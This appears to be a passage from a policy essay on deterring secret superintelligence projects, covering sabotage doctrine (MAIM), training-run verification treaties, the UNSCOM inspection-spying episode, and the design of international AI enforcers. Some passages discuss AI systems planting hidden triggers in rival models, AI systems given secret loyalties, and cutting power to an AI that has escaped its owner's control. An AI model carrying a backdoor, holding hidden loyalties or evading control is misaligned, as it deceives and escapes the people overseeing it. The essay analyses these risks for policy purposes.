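Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that governments fear being overwhelmed by a rival that alone controls a superintelligence, and also fear the danger to everyone if a rival loses control of one. They therefore predict that "states will act to disable threatening AI projects", whether or not any government adopts this as a doctrine. The projects are also easy to attack at present. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point to lax security at most laboratories, data centers too large and hot to bury easily, and chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years.

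The attacks would follow an escalation ladder, from espionage and covert sabotage, through open cyberattacks and strikes on data centers, to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether it needs to do more. To keep the arrangement stable, governments would discuss which projects they would attack, build data centers away from cities, allow inspections and avoid fortifying their sites.

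MAIM has no sanctioned project. Any project that pulls far enough ahead becomes a target, including one whose lead is meant only for policing others. A sanctioned project could avoid becoming a target only if the main powers shared control of it or trusted whoever ran it.

### Denial and punishment

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis tested the proposal against ordinary deterrence theory, which distinguishes denial from punishment. Deterrence by denial makes an action likely to fail, as when a country arms an ally so that an invader would probably lose. Deterrence by punishment makes the action not worth taking even if it succeeds, as when governments threaten sanctions. Threatening to sabotage an AI project is denial, while threatening to attack unrelated targets is punishment. Strategists often consider denial more stable, provided it can make the action fail.

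Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND point out that a government loses its AI program whether it gives the program up or continues and suffers a successful attack, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the government continues, because protecting the project takes money and staff away from research, and because rivals can steer the project toward safer methods by threatening to attack the riskiest ones.

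Secrecy weakens the threat further because rivals may never find the project. Suppose a government values a successful secret project at 100 and would spend 10 on the attempt. Rivals have a 40 percent chance of finding the project in time, and their sabotage works half the time. The project then has a 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80 percent chance of surviving, and its expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70. To cancel that gain, rivals would have to impose a punishment worth 70/0.4 = 175 every time they found a project. The table repeats the calculation for other invented odds.

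| Chance of finding the project | Chance that sabotage works | Chance that the project survives | Punishment needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 80% | 175 |
| 40% | 90% | 64% | 135 |
| 90% | 50% | 55% | 50 |
| 90% | 90% | 19% | 10 |

Better sabotage lowers the necessary punishment by about a quarter when detection is poor, while better detection lowers it by more than two-thirds even without better sabotage. If the target doubts that its rivals would carry out the punishment, the rivals have to threaten a larger one.

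### Where to draw the line

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A government under nuclear attack can see the missiles and usually knows who fired them. AI improves in small steps, so a country could approach superintelligence without ever taking a step that clearly justified an attack.

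Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be justified if a rival had a large fleet of AIs doing AI research without human help. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice and intervene. MIRI thinks it could go too fast for that, and that setting the threshold for sabotage there leaves almost no margin for error. Speed is less of a problem with a secret project than with an open one, because a secret project has fewer chips. On Gan's assumption about research speed, an intelligence explosion that took the sanctioned side a month would take a project with 1/200 of its research chips about 14 months. The extra time helps only if someone is monitoring the right site, and chips doing automated research look the same from outside as chips doing anything else.

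Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no country has tested them by taking down the power grid. But an attack on the grid would be obvious to its victims, and a vague threat does less to deter a government that expects to go unnoticed.

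MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. A treaty could do this by treating any undeclared cluster above a certain size as a violation, whatever its owners use it for. Governments would still have to find the cluster, but they could act without judging how capable a hidden AI had become.

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of attack would give governments leverage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, since a government needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A government could avoid this problem only by threatening targets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, which the other side would have good reason to resist as blackmail.

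In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold writes that a government might sabotage a harmless project after seeing a rival stockpile chips for a national cloud service, or do nothing because it missed a new design for AI systems. Arnold cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 even though the company was publicly known. A hidden project would also have a reason to spread false reports that it was struggling.

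### Copies, spare sites and repairs

Sabotage has to do damage that a project cannot quickly undo. Developers save copies of a model's weights throughout training and monitor its performance. If hackers corrupt a training run, the developer can go back to the last good copy. A project that saved a copy every day and noticed the damage after ten days would lose about ten days of work. To cause a longer delay, saboteurs would have to do the damage gradually enough to escape notice or corrupt the stored copies too.

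Once training is finished, copies protect the project even better. A five-terabyte model fits on a few hard drives, which an engineer could keep in a safe. Bombing the data center would stop the project from training a better model and limit how many copies it could run, but it would not destroy the finished one. Bombing might be enough against an army that needs millions of copies, but it would do little against someone who needs a single AI's help with a pathogen.

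A project can protect its chips by dispersing them. Wildeford and Delaney note that developers could rebuild destroyed data centers, move training elsewhere or spread it across many sites. If a project divided its chips equally among ten sites and the leader destroyed seven of them, the attack would delay the project by about a year, by the formula from the discussion of Stuxnet. Under an agreement that controlled chip factories, the loss of chips would be lasting, whereas the owners could soon repair sabotaged software.

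The whole strategy has so far been tested only in role-playing exercises. MIRI reports that players acting as the United States and China commonly sabotage each other's projects in secret, which slows both sides but does not stop them. Abecassis had not yet seen hacking, spying or even air strikes halt AI development in any of these games, but says that the sample is small.

Air strikes have now hit data centers, though nobody was trying to stop an AI project. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region went offline, disrupting many cloud services. By late March 3, Amazon was already reporting on its repair work, according to Fortune (2026). The strikes show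 that cheap drones can damage a data center, but they don't show how to find a hidden one, because these were commercial sites at known addresses.

Attacking the power supply is an alternative to attacking the building. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) studies how American officials might cut off an AI that had escaped its owner's control. In two recent cases, on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. A secret project that generated all its own electricity to hide from inspectors would be even harder to shut down from outside.

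### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

The threat also has to be believable, and the target can make threats of its own. In 2018 the American government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney argue that Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear retaliation.

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats the RAND team's judgment that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A government that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could also prevent later attacks. RAND feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other obsessively and might start a war over a misunderstanding.

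The number of targets matters less for a secret project, which might occupy a few buildings. An attack on a few illegal sites, backed by a treaty, would be smaller and easier to justify than an attack on a country's whole AI industry. The host government could still retaliate, and it could deny that the site had anything to do with AI more easily than the owner of a famous data center could.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, breaks MAIM into three claims about an American bid for superintelligence and gives a rough probability for each:

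1. China expects that it would lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence (70 percent).
2. If so, China attacks, and delays American development by at least six months (60 percent).
3. If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these together gives about 25 percent for a project that everyone can see. If the Americans hid theirs and had an even chance of staying hidden, the estimate would fall to about 13 percent. Delaney adds that even a working standoff might not last, because a country could attempt a secret breakout, and that whether it tried would depend on verification. So MAIM needs good detection of secret projects as much as an agreement does.

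Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM a natural path to such an agreement, because governments that could disable each other's projects would have a reason to accept inspections and a way to stop violators. They also say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. That is a fair reply to the warnings about poor intelligence and early strikes, since governments would face both problems even without MAIM, but it does less to answer the doubts about whether sabotage works.

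### What better hacking AI would change

Models such as Claude Mythos can find and exploit software flaws faster than many owners repair them, which strengthens the threat of sabotage. Once inside a rival's computers, the leader's AI could alter training data, introduce small errors into the code or damage saved copies of the model. It could also plant a hidden instruction that makes the finished model misbehave when it receives a signal. Delaney points out that an attacker might only need to claim to have done this. A government that could not rule it out might not trust its own AI with weapons. If the rival project were secret, though, making the claim would reveal that the leader had found it.

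In the table, better hacking corresponds to a higher chance that sabotage works, which helps much less than a higher chance of finding the project. Sabotage could also make a hidden AI more dangerous. A model trained on corrupted data might be less capable, or it might be just as capable but behave in ways its developers did not intend. The saboteur could not test which had happened.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes, without the lesser steps that let both sides test each other's resolve. MAIM's proponents therefore have a reason to want AI projects to stay vulnerable. One policy Delaney lists for people who favor MAIM is that developers should not adopt the strictest level of cybersecurity.

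That advice conflicts with relying on a lead. If Chinese spies can sabotage a laboratory, they can also steal from it, and stolen methods would help a secret project more than anything else it could steal except a finished model. A supporter of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay accepts this and even counts stealing a model as a kind of sabotage, because the theft narrows the gap between rivals. Narrowing the gap may calm a nervous government, but it also gives dangerous abilities to more people, and absolute harm depends on how widely those abilities spread.

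### A lead as a provocation

The leader has more to lose from an exchange of sabotage than a hidden project does, because its data centers are in known locations and its customers notice when its services fail. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that such sites will attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that the United States lacks a clear strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of its AI. It recommends a detailed, mostly secret plan for officials and a short, less specific public warning, backed by measures such as sanctions.

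A wider lead may make large states more likely to attack the leader, even if it makes small hidden projects harmless. Foreign governments might fear what *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling," in which the United States uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their countries' survival. Hendrycks and Khoja think countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting the leader or stealing its best models. The leader might reduce these fears by sharing its technology or accepting limits on its use, though this would give up some of its lead.

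How frightened governments would be depends partly on how suddenly AI improves. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, with no single moment that lets one country disarm the rest. If so, rivals would have little reason to strike first. METR found that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate in 2026. This speedup came sooner than forecasters expected, which is some evidence against a slow transition, though it is still far from an intelligence explosion.

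Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and that the United States protect its own by hiding, dispersing and fortifying it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prefer resilience to limiting AI or trying to win the race. These measures would make a first strike less tempting. But if every country hid and dispersed its legitimate data centers, inspectors could no longer treat concealment as a sign of cheating, and a secret project would be much harder to identify.

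### Mutual warning without limits on AI

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, August 2026) describes an agreement that would not threaten anyone's progress. The United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain size on the chips the agreement covered, and would let monitors follow each one. They could train whatever they liked, but an undeclared run above the threshold would violate the agreement.

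Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A jointly run technical office would compare these records with lists of chips and could ask for access to a site if they did not match. The two governments would agree beforehand on the consequences of a serious breach, such as more inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets.

The agreement would protect each side from surprise, which is valuable if the alternative is an emergency effort to catch up. It would also remove one motive for secrecy, because developers could do a run without hiding it. The governments that still hid projects would mostly be those that wanted to surprise their rivals.

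Daley admits that a government might refuse the agreement if it expected its lead to become permanent, since warning its rivals would only help them respond. So the agreement is most likely when no country could rely on its lead to deal with a secret project.

Monitoring would have to work while a model was still in training. Daley writes that if inspectors discovered a forbidden run after its owners had finished and copied the model, they would have "information, not a warning". The size threshold would also become less useful as methods improved. A finished model can gain new abilities without another training run by using more computing power on each answer. The agreement would do nothing about an absolute harm from a run that both sides had properly declared.

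Daley mainly worries that solving one verification problem makes another worse. Detailed records of chip use might reveal how a laboratory works or how quickly a country could mobilize its computers, and AI is good at drawing such conclusions from scattered data. A government that fears this will release less, which leaves its rival less certain. Opponents of the agreement can then use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the government's fear.

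Nuclear negotiators had a similar dispute in 1963. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check for secret underground tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. To avoid a similar deadlock, Daley wants monitoring systems that reveal only that a training run complies, and would let the inspected side check what else the systems collected. Nobody has shown that this would work against a determined state.

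Daley also wants scientists from both countries to test the methods together before their governments settle on negotiating positions. Scientists took two decades to do this for a later nuclear test ban.

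## When the leading project enforces the rules

Daley's fear that monitors might learn more than they need has a precedent in Iraq. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and to help the IAEA deal with Iraq's nuclear program. Iraq had to let the inspectors go anywhere in the country without notice. The inspectors came to rely on the intelligence services of a few governments, and in early 1999 newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections for its own spying.

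### Why the inspectors needed spies

Inspectors who have the right to go anywhere still need to know where to look. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996) describes Iraq's weapons declarations as incomplete and misleading. UNSCOM sent copies to about 60 governments, and some replied with intelligence about sites that Iraq had not mentioned. American analysts had pictures of large saucer-shaped objects, but could not identify them as magnets for enriching uranium until an informant helped. David Kay, who led early nuclear inspections, said in Frontline's television documentary *Spying on Saddam* (1999) that he doubted he would have found anything without such help.

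One condition of the help was that UNSCOM's chairman and chief inspectors could look at satellite photographs but not keep them. So UNSCOM borrowed an American U-2 spy plane, which began flying over Iraq in September 1991. UNSCOM chose the places to photograph and kept the film. By 1996, according to Tucker, its own analysts were picking most of the sites for surprise inspections.

In August 1995 one of Saddam Hussein's sons-in-law defected and described weapons programs that the inspectors had missed. UNSCOM then began to study how Iraq hid things, and needed more sensitive outside help to do it. Its teams raided suspicious sites while the U-2 watched for movement and inspectors listened to Iraqi radio traffic. According to TIME, Israel's intelligence agency supplied scanners for intercepting the radio traffic. The Iraqi units that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so anyone listening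 for weapons also learned about his security. Kay called the arrangement "always a bargain with the devil".

### The reports of 1999

*US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, January 1999) reported that American agencies had used the listening operation to penetrate Iraq's intelligence services and track Saddam Hussein. Scott Ritter, the American inspector who had led UNSCOM's work on concealment, said the UN had controlled the operation until the spring of 1998. He said the United States then pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw, took over and automated the system, and passed nothing back. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, said this was completely false.

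American officials confirmed part of this account, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. They said they had installed listening equipment at UNSCOM's request, given UNSCOM the material relevant to its work and kept the rest. They blamed Iraq for using the same organizations to guard both its weapons and its regime.

A second report, in March, was more damaging. The United States had built radio relays so that UNSCOM could watch its remote cameras live from Baghdad. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* relates the Washington Post's finding that American technicians had hidden antennas in the relays to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, which had nothing to do with banned weapons. Rolf Ekeus, who chaired UNSCOM until 1997, called the operation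 "a fatal lack of judgment". The Irish Times' *America 'exploited' UN Iraq arms inspectors* reports that he said in 2002 that the Americans had also wanted to know where Saddam Hussein was hiding, information that would interest anyone planning to target him.

It is unclear whether this intelligence helped the United States and Britain choose targets when they bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998. Bombs hit the home of the official who ran both the concealment effort and Saddam Hussein's personal security. Ritter believes his team's information guided some of the bombs. Butler strongly doubted it, because the Pentagon had many other sources.

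### What the spying cost

The spying was only one reason the inspections ended. Iraq had stopped them in August 1998, and Russia, France and China already wanted to lift the economic sanctions that gave Iraq a reason to cooperate. Kay blamed Iraq's behavior for undermining UNSCOM, and thought Ritter had finished it off by talking. But Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, and now UNSCOM could not convincingly deny it, because its leaders had not known what was inside their equipment. Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished, and Butler announced that he would leave. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission. Three of the five permanent members abstained, mainly over the terms for lifting sanctions, as Ekeus explained in Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* (2000).

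The world lost a valuable inspection system. A panel of experts, most from UNSCOM and the IAEA, reported in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels* (1999) that the inspectors had accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles and overseen the destruction of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. The panel recommended that the UN employ more inspectors directly instead of borrowing them, buy its own equipment, and use the monitoring system only for monitoring. It also said governments could give the inspectors intelligence but should get none back.

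The new commission adopted much of this. Its inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles of banned weapons by the following March, when the United States led an invasion. The reforms made the inspectors more independent but gave nobody a way to restrain the strongest member.

An AI agreement could have the same weakness. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's verification cannot be "trustless", as its supporters hope, because each side would still have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying. Better AI would increase this risk, because an enforcer that used AI to compare a country's customs forms, phone calls and electricity bills to find a hidden data center could use the same data to find a dissident, a trade secret or a submarine.

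### The case for strong enforcement

An enforcer becomes a hegemon when it can impose its will on all others without their effective consent. Bostrom's broader term "singleton" means a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a dominant AI, a democratic world government, or a set of global rules that countries reliably enforce. So a regime strong enough to stop every secret project might be a singleton but not a hegemon, if its members kept control of it.

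In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom explains why the world might need such a regime. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are useful or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If physicists had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials, some people would have used one, and punishing them afterward would not have helped. Bostrom argues that the world would then need policing good enough to stop almost every individual in advance, and global governance strong enough to stop any state that refused to take part.

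To show what that might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, which AI and human officers monitor for signs of forbidden work. He does not recommend building such a system now. He warns that it could enable global despotism, and that even preparing it for an emergency is risky.

An AI that lets a small group make a pandemic pathogen would come close to a black ball. The fewer chips the AI needed, the more intrusive the policing would have to be. Enforcers could watch buildings if it took 10,000 chips, but they would have to watch people if better methods cut the number to one. Slowing the spread of methods therefore also limits how much power an enforcer needs.

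### Four tests

1. *Who holds the strongest AI?* If one government does, the others may be unable to resist it, whatever the treaty gives them on paper.
2. *Can members inspect the enforcer and switch it off?* UNSCOM's chairman could do neither with the hidden antennas.
3. *Do its tools serve other ends?* A device that reports only whether a chip is training a model is hard to abuse. Software that can break into any computer is easy to abuse.
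4. *Can members leave?* Members that can leave safely have leverage over how the enforcer behaves.

The fourth test, whether members can leave, conflicts with the purpose of a strict agreement. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A ban on superintelligence that allowed this would offer little protection. A regime that stops members from leaving can still let them change its rules or dismiss its officials, which makes the second test more important.

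By 1998 UNSCOM was doing badly on all four tests, at least from Iraq's point of view, but Iraq could still shut the inspectors out. A leading project that could find and disable data centers from abroad would not need the host country's permission to enter.

### A lead over cheats is also a lead over members

A large lead over secret projects makes detecting them less necessary, but it also makes members less able to restrain the leader. In the branch of *AI 2040* with a secret project of 500,000 H100-equivalents, the sanctioned side has 200 times as many research chips as the secret project. If one country owned all of them, the other members would have none to restrain it with. If four countries each owned a quarter, each would have 50 times as many as the secret project, and the other three would together have three times as many as a country that abused its position. With ten equal owners,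 each would have 20 times as many as the secret project, and the other nine would together have nine times as many as the abuser.

Secret methods would upset this balance. If one of the four countries found methods that made its chips four times as productive and kept them secret, the other three together would have only three-quarters of its effective computing power. That country's lead over the secret project would also grow fourfold. The members could restore the balance by sharing the methods, but this would make the methods more likely to reach the secret project.

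So the members can have both protections only if they hold the lead jointly and it depends mainly on chips. The table applies the four tests to four designs.

| Design | Strongest AI | Inspecting or stopping the enforcer | Other uses of its tools | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state leads and polices | That state | Only with its permission | Its army and spies would want them | Only with its permission |
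| A joint project polices | The project, and perhaps its host | Possible if no bloc controls the votes | The charter can forbid them | Depends on the charter |
| Rivals hold each other's data centers at risk | Two or more rivals | The rivals can; small countries cannot | Threats could serve other disputes | Possible, at great cost |
| AI systems carry out penalties | Depends on who builds them | Difficult to allow without helping cheats | Few, if the system is narrow | Difficult once penalties are automatic |

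### One state leads and polices

A single state could act quickly because it wouldn't need other states' votes, and fewer people could leak its methods. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a project with a division to track adversaries' AI and prepare for military threats, stolen models and internal power grabs. The project would also develop ways to verify international agreements. The same organization would thus hold powerful AI, spy on its rivals and design the tools for judging whether they had cheated. Planning for internal power grabs is sensible, but it may not help if the project's own leaders are the ones seizing power.

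Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, explain why that could happen. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that does their jobs would remove this check. The paper identifies three dangers. Leaders could build an AI workforce that is loyal only to them. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. And a few people could gain exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup, such as hacking, planning and weapons design.

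Policing secret projects would give a government respectable reasons to keep the best hacking AI to itself and hide how it is used. It could say that only the enforcer should have such a system, and that secrecy avoids warning cheats. Davidson and colleagues would instead give several independent groups access to powerful AI and have auditors check systems for hidden loyalties.

The United States did not use its atomic monopoly to rule the world, as a defender of American leadership could point out. That is fair evidence about the leaders of the time, but any attack would have needed the cooperation of thousands of people and several allies, which an AI-enabled enforcer might not need.

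### A joint project polices

A joint project could spread control by requiring several members to approve each act of enforcement. Suppose each member has an 80 percent chance of approving a justified attack and a 20 percent chance of approving an unjustified one, and that members decide independently. These invented figures give the following results.

| Approval needed | Justified attacks that go ahead | Unjustified attacks that go ahead |
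|---|---|---|
| One member acting alone | 80% | 20% |
| Both of two members | 64% | 4% |
| Any three of five members | 94% | 6% |
| All five members | 33% | 0.03% |

Approval by three of five members is better than action by a single state on both counts. The benefit disappears if three of the five are allies that always vote together, because the bloc then decides everything and the results are again 80 and 20 percent. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan for this reason. Requiring unanimity protects against a bloc but would also stop most justified attacks.

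Votes also matter only if no member can act without them. If the project's data centers were all in one country, that country's government could seize them, or copy the model and use it alone. Spreading the data centers among members, or dividing the means of running them, would make this harder. UNSCOM's experience suggests that where the staff and equipment come from matters just as much. A project that borrowed its engineers from national laboratories and its chips from one member could contain other governments' spying equipment from the first day.

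MIRI's halt would have a joint enforcer but no leading AI, so the enforcer would find it harder to become a hegemon. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that centrally controlling chips, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government. They argue that the present course is worse, because a private company may build superintelligence and leave between one and ten people in control of it. They suggest limiting the new powers to narrow purposes, having several countries control them and making their use public.

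That argument is strong if superintelligence is near and its builders can control it. It is weaker as a defense against ordinary repression, since a government could misuse a register of AI researchers even if no one was about to build a superintelligence. The coalition could also sanction or attack countries that refused to join, even though they would have no vote.

### Rivals hold each other's data centers at risk

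Rivals can restrain each other without a central enforcer. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any bid for dominance, and Plan A would formalize a similar threat through mutually assured compute destruction. A country that tried to dominate its rivals would risk having them shut down most of its AI.

Plan A is also meant to use transparency in place of a single regulator. If companies publish their methods, each country's regulator can see what the others allow and bargain until the rules match, so no central office needs to know everyone's secrets. New companies could also catch up by buying chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's prediction that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power.

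One critic of the scenario objects that the two governments would have no procedure for settling disputes. In the story, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators think it is safe and American ones do not. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and after threats and shouting they agree on a ban, which the critic calls realpolitik. Agreements usually narrow what the parties can fight over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. Few governments would give a rival power over their economies without knowing what would happen before the destruction began. A procedure that suited Washington would probably not suit Beijing, and neither would want smaller countries to decide.

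A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure. The member thought open research and the threat of destruction would still be better than no agreement. That is probably right for the two largest powers, but a small country could not switch off anyone's data centers, so it would depend on the others staying divided.

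Plan A would let China nearly catch up with the United States in chips and methods. Davidson argues in an essay for Forethought that if the deal then collapsed and nobody destroyed the data centers, China's industrial strength could bring it complete dominance, probably under a single global dictator. He thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises this risk, but he would like a version that keeps the balance between the two countries closer to today's.

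### Whether the monitoring would become surveillance

Critics have also called Plan A a surveillance state. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that Plan A's rules resemble American controls on addictive medicines. Factories and buyers register with the government and accept inspections, and most people never notice. It adds that the American government imposed identity checks on buyers of some AI chips in January 2026, with little public protest.

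This is a good answer about chips, but the critic who complained of realpolitik also worried about what people type into AI systems. Plan A would let governments tap the data centers where nearly all AI runs, and the scenario assumes that most of the economy will depend on AI. By the critic's account, Plan A would reserve at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for consumer services with guaranteed privacy, and would allow up to 100 billion, about a million times as many, without that guarantee. New open-weight models, which people could run on their own machines, would be illegal.

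The AI Futures Project's member answered that Plan A would still work reasonably well with much more private use and without the ban on open models. But if the privacy rules are so easy to change, a government could also remove them. One commenter argued that for every plan to spread power, there is an otherwise identical plan that concentrates power in the hands of whoever carries it out, and that the governments in charge would prefer the second plan. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* concedes that a less idealistic government could ban open models and drop the duty to publish methods. The antennas in UNSCOM's relays were a similar small change to equipment that everyone had approved.

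### AI systems that carry out penalties

In all three designs, people decide whether to punish a violator, and they might hesitate. Davidson's idea of letting AI systems order the bombing of data centers would remove that hesitation. A government planning to break the agreement could no longer hope that fear, division or pressure from chip companies would stop its rival from punishing it.

The drawback of an automated system is that nobody could stop a mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. Suppose two automated systems, one on each side, each have a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm on any given day. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 7 percent. Under Plan A, a false alarm could lead to the destruction of most of the world's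 industry.

Members would also have to decide who, if anyone, could switch the system off. If any government could do so alone, one that planned to cheat would switch it off first. If nobody could, the members would have created an enforcer outside their control. Requiring several rivals to agree would be a compromise, but governments that planned to cheat together could still disable the system and leave the others unprotected.

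Secret loyalties are a problem here too. Davidson, who proposed automated bombing, was also the lead author of *AI-Enabled Coups*. The paper's concerns are compatible with his proposal because a system that follows a published treaty is different from one that obeys a president. But the treaty's members would need to know which kind they had, and one member could have trained the system to ignore that member's violations. Automating the attack would also remove the soldiers who might refuse an illegal order.

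A milder version would automate only penalties that people can reverse. When an AI system saw a suspicious training run, it could withhold the coded messages that Plan A's chips need for two days while people examined the evidence. Even if each side's system raised a false alarm once every 1,000 days, there would be only about seven needless halts in ten years. This would not work against a government that had already disabled the mechanism in its chips. Its rivals would still have to decide whether to bomb, perhaps within days.
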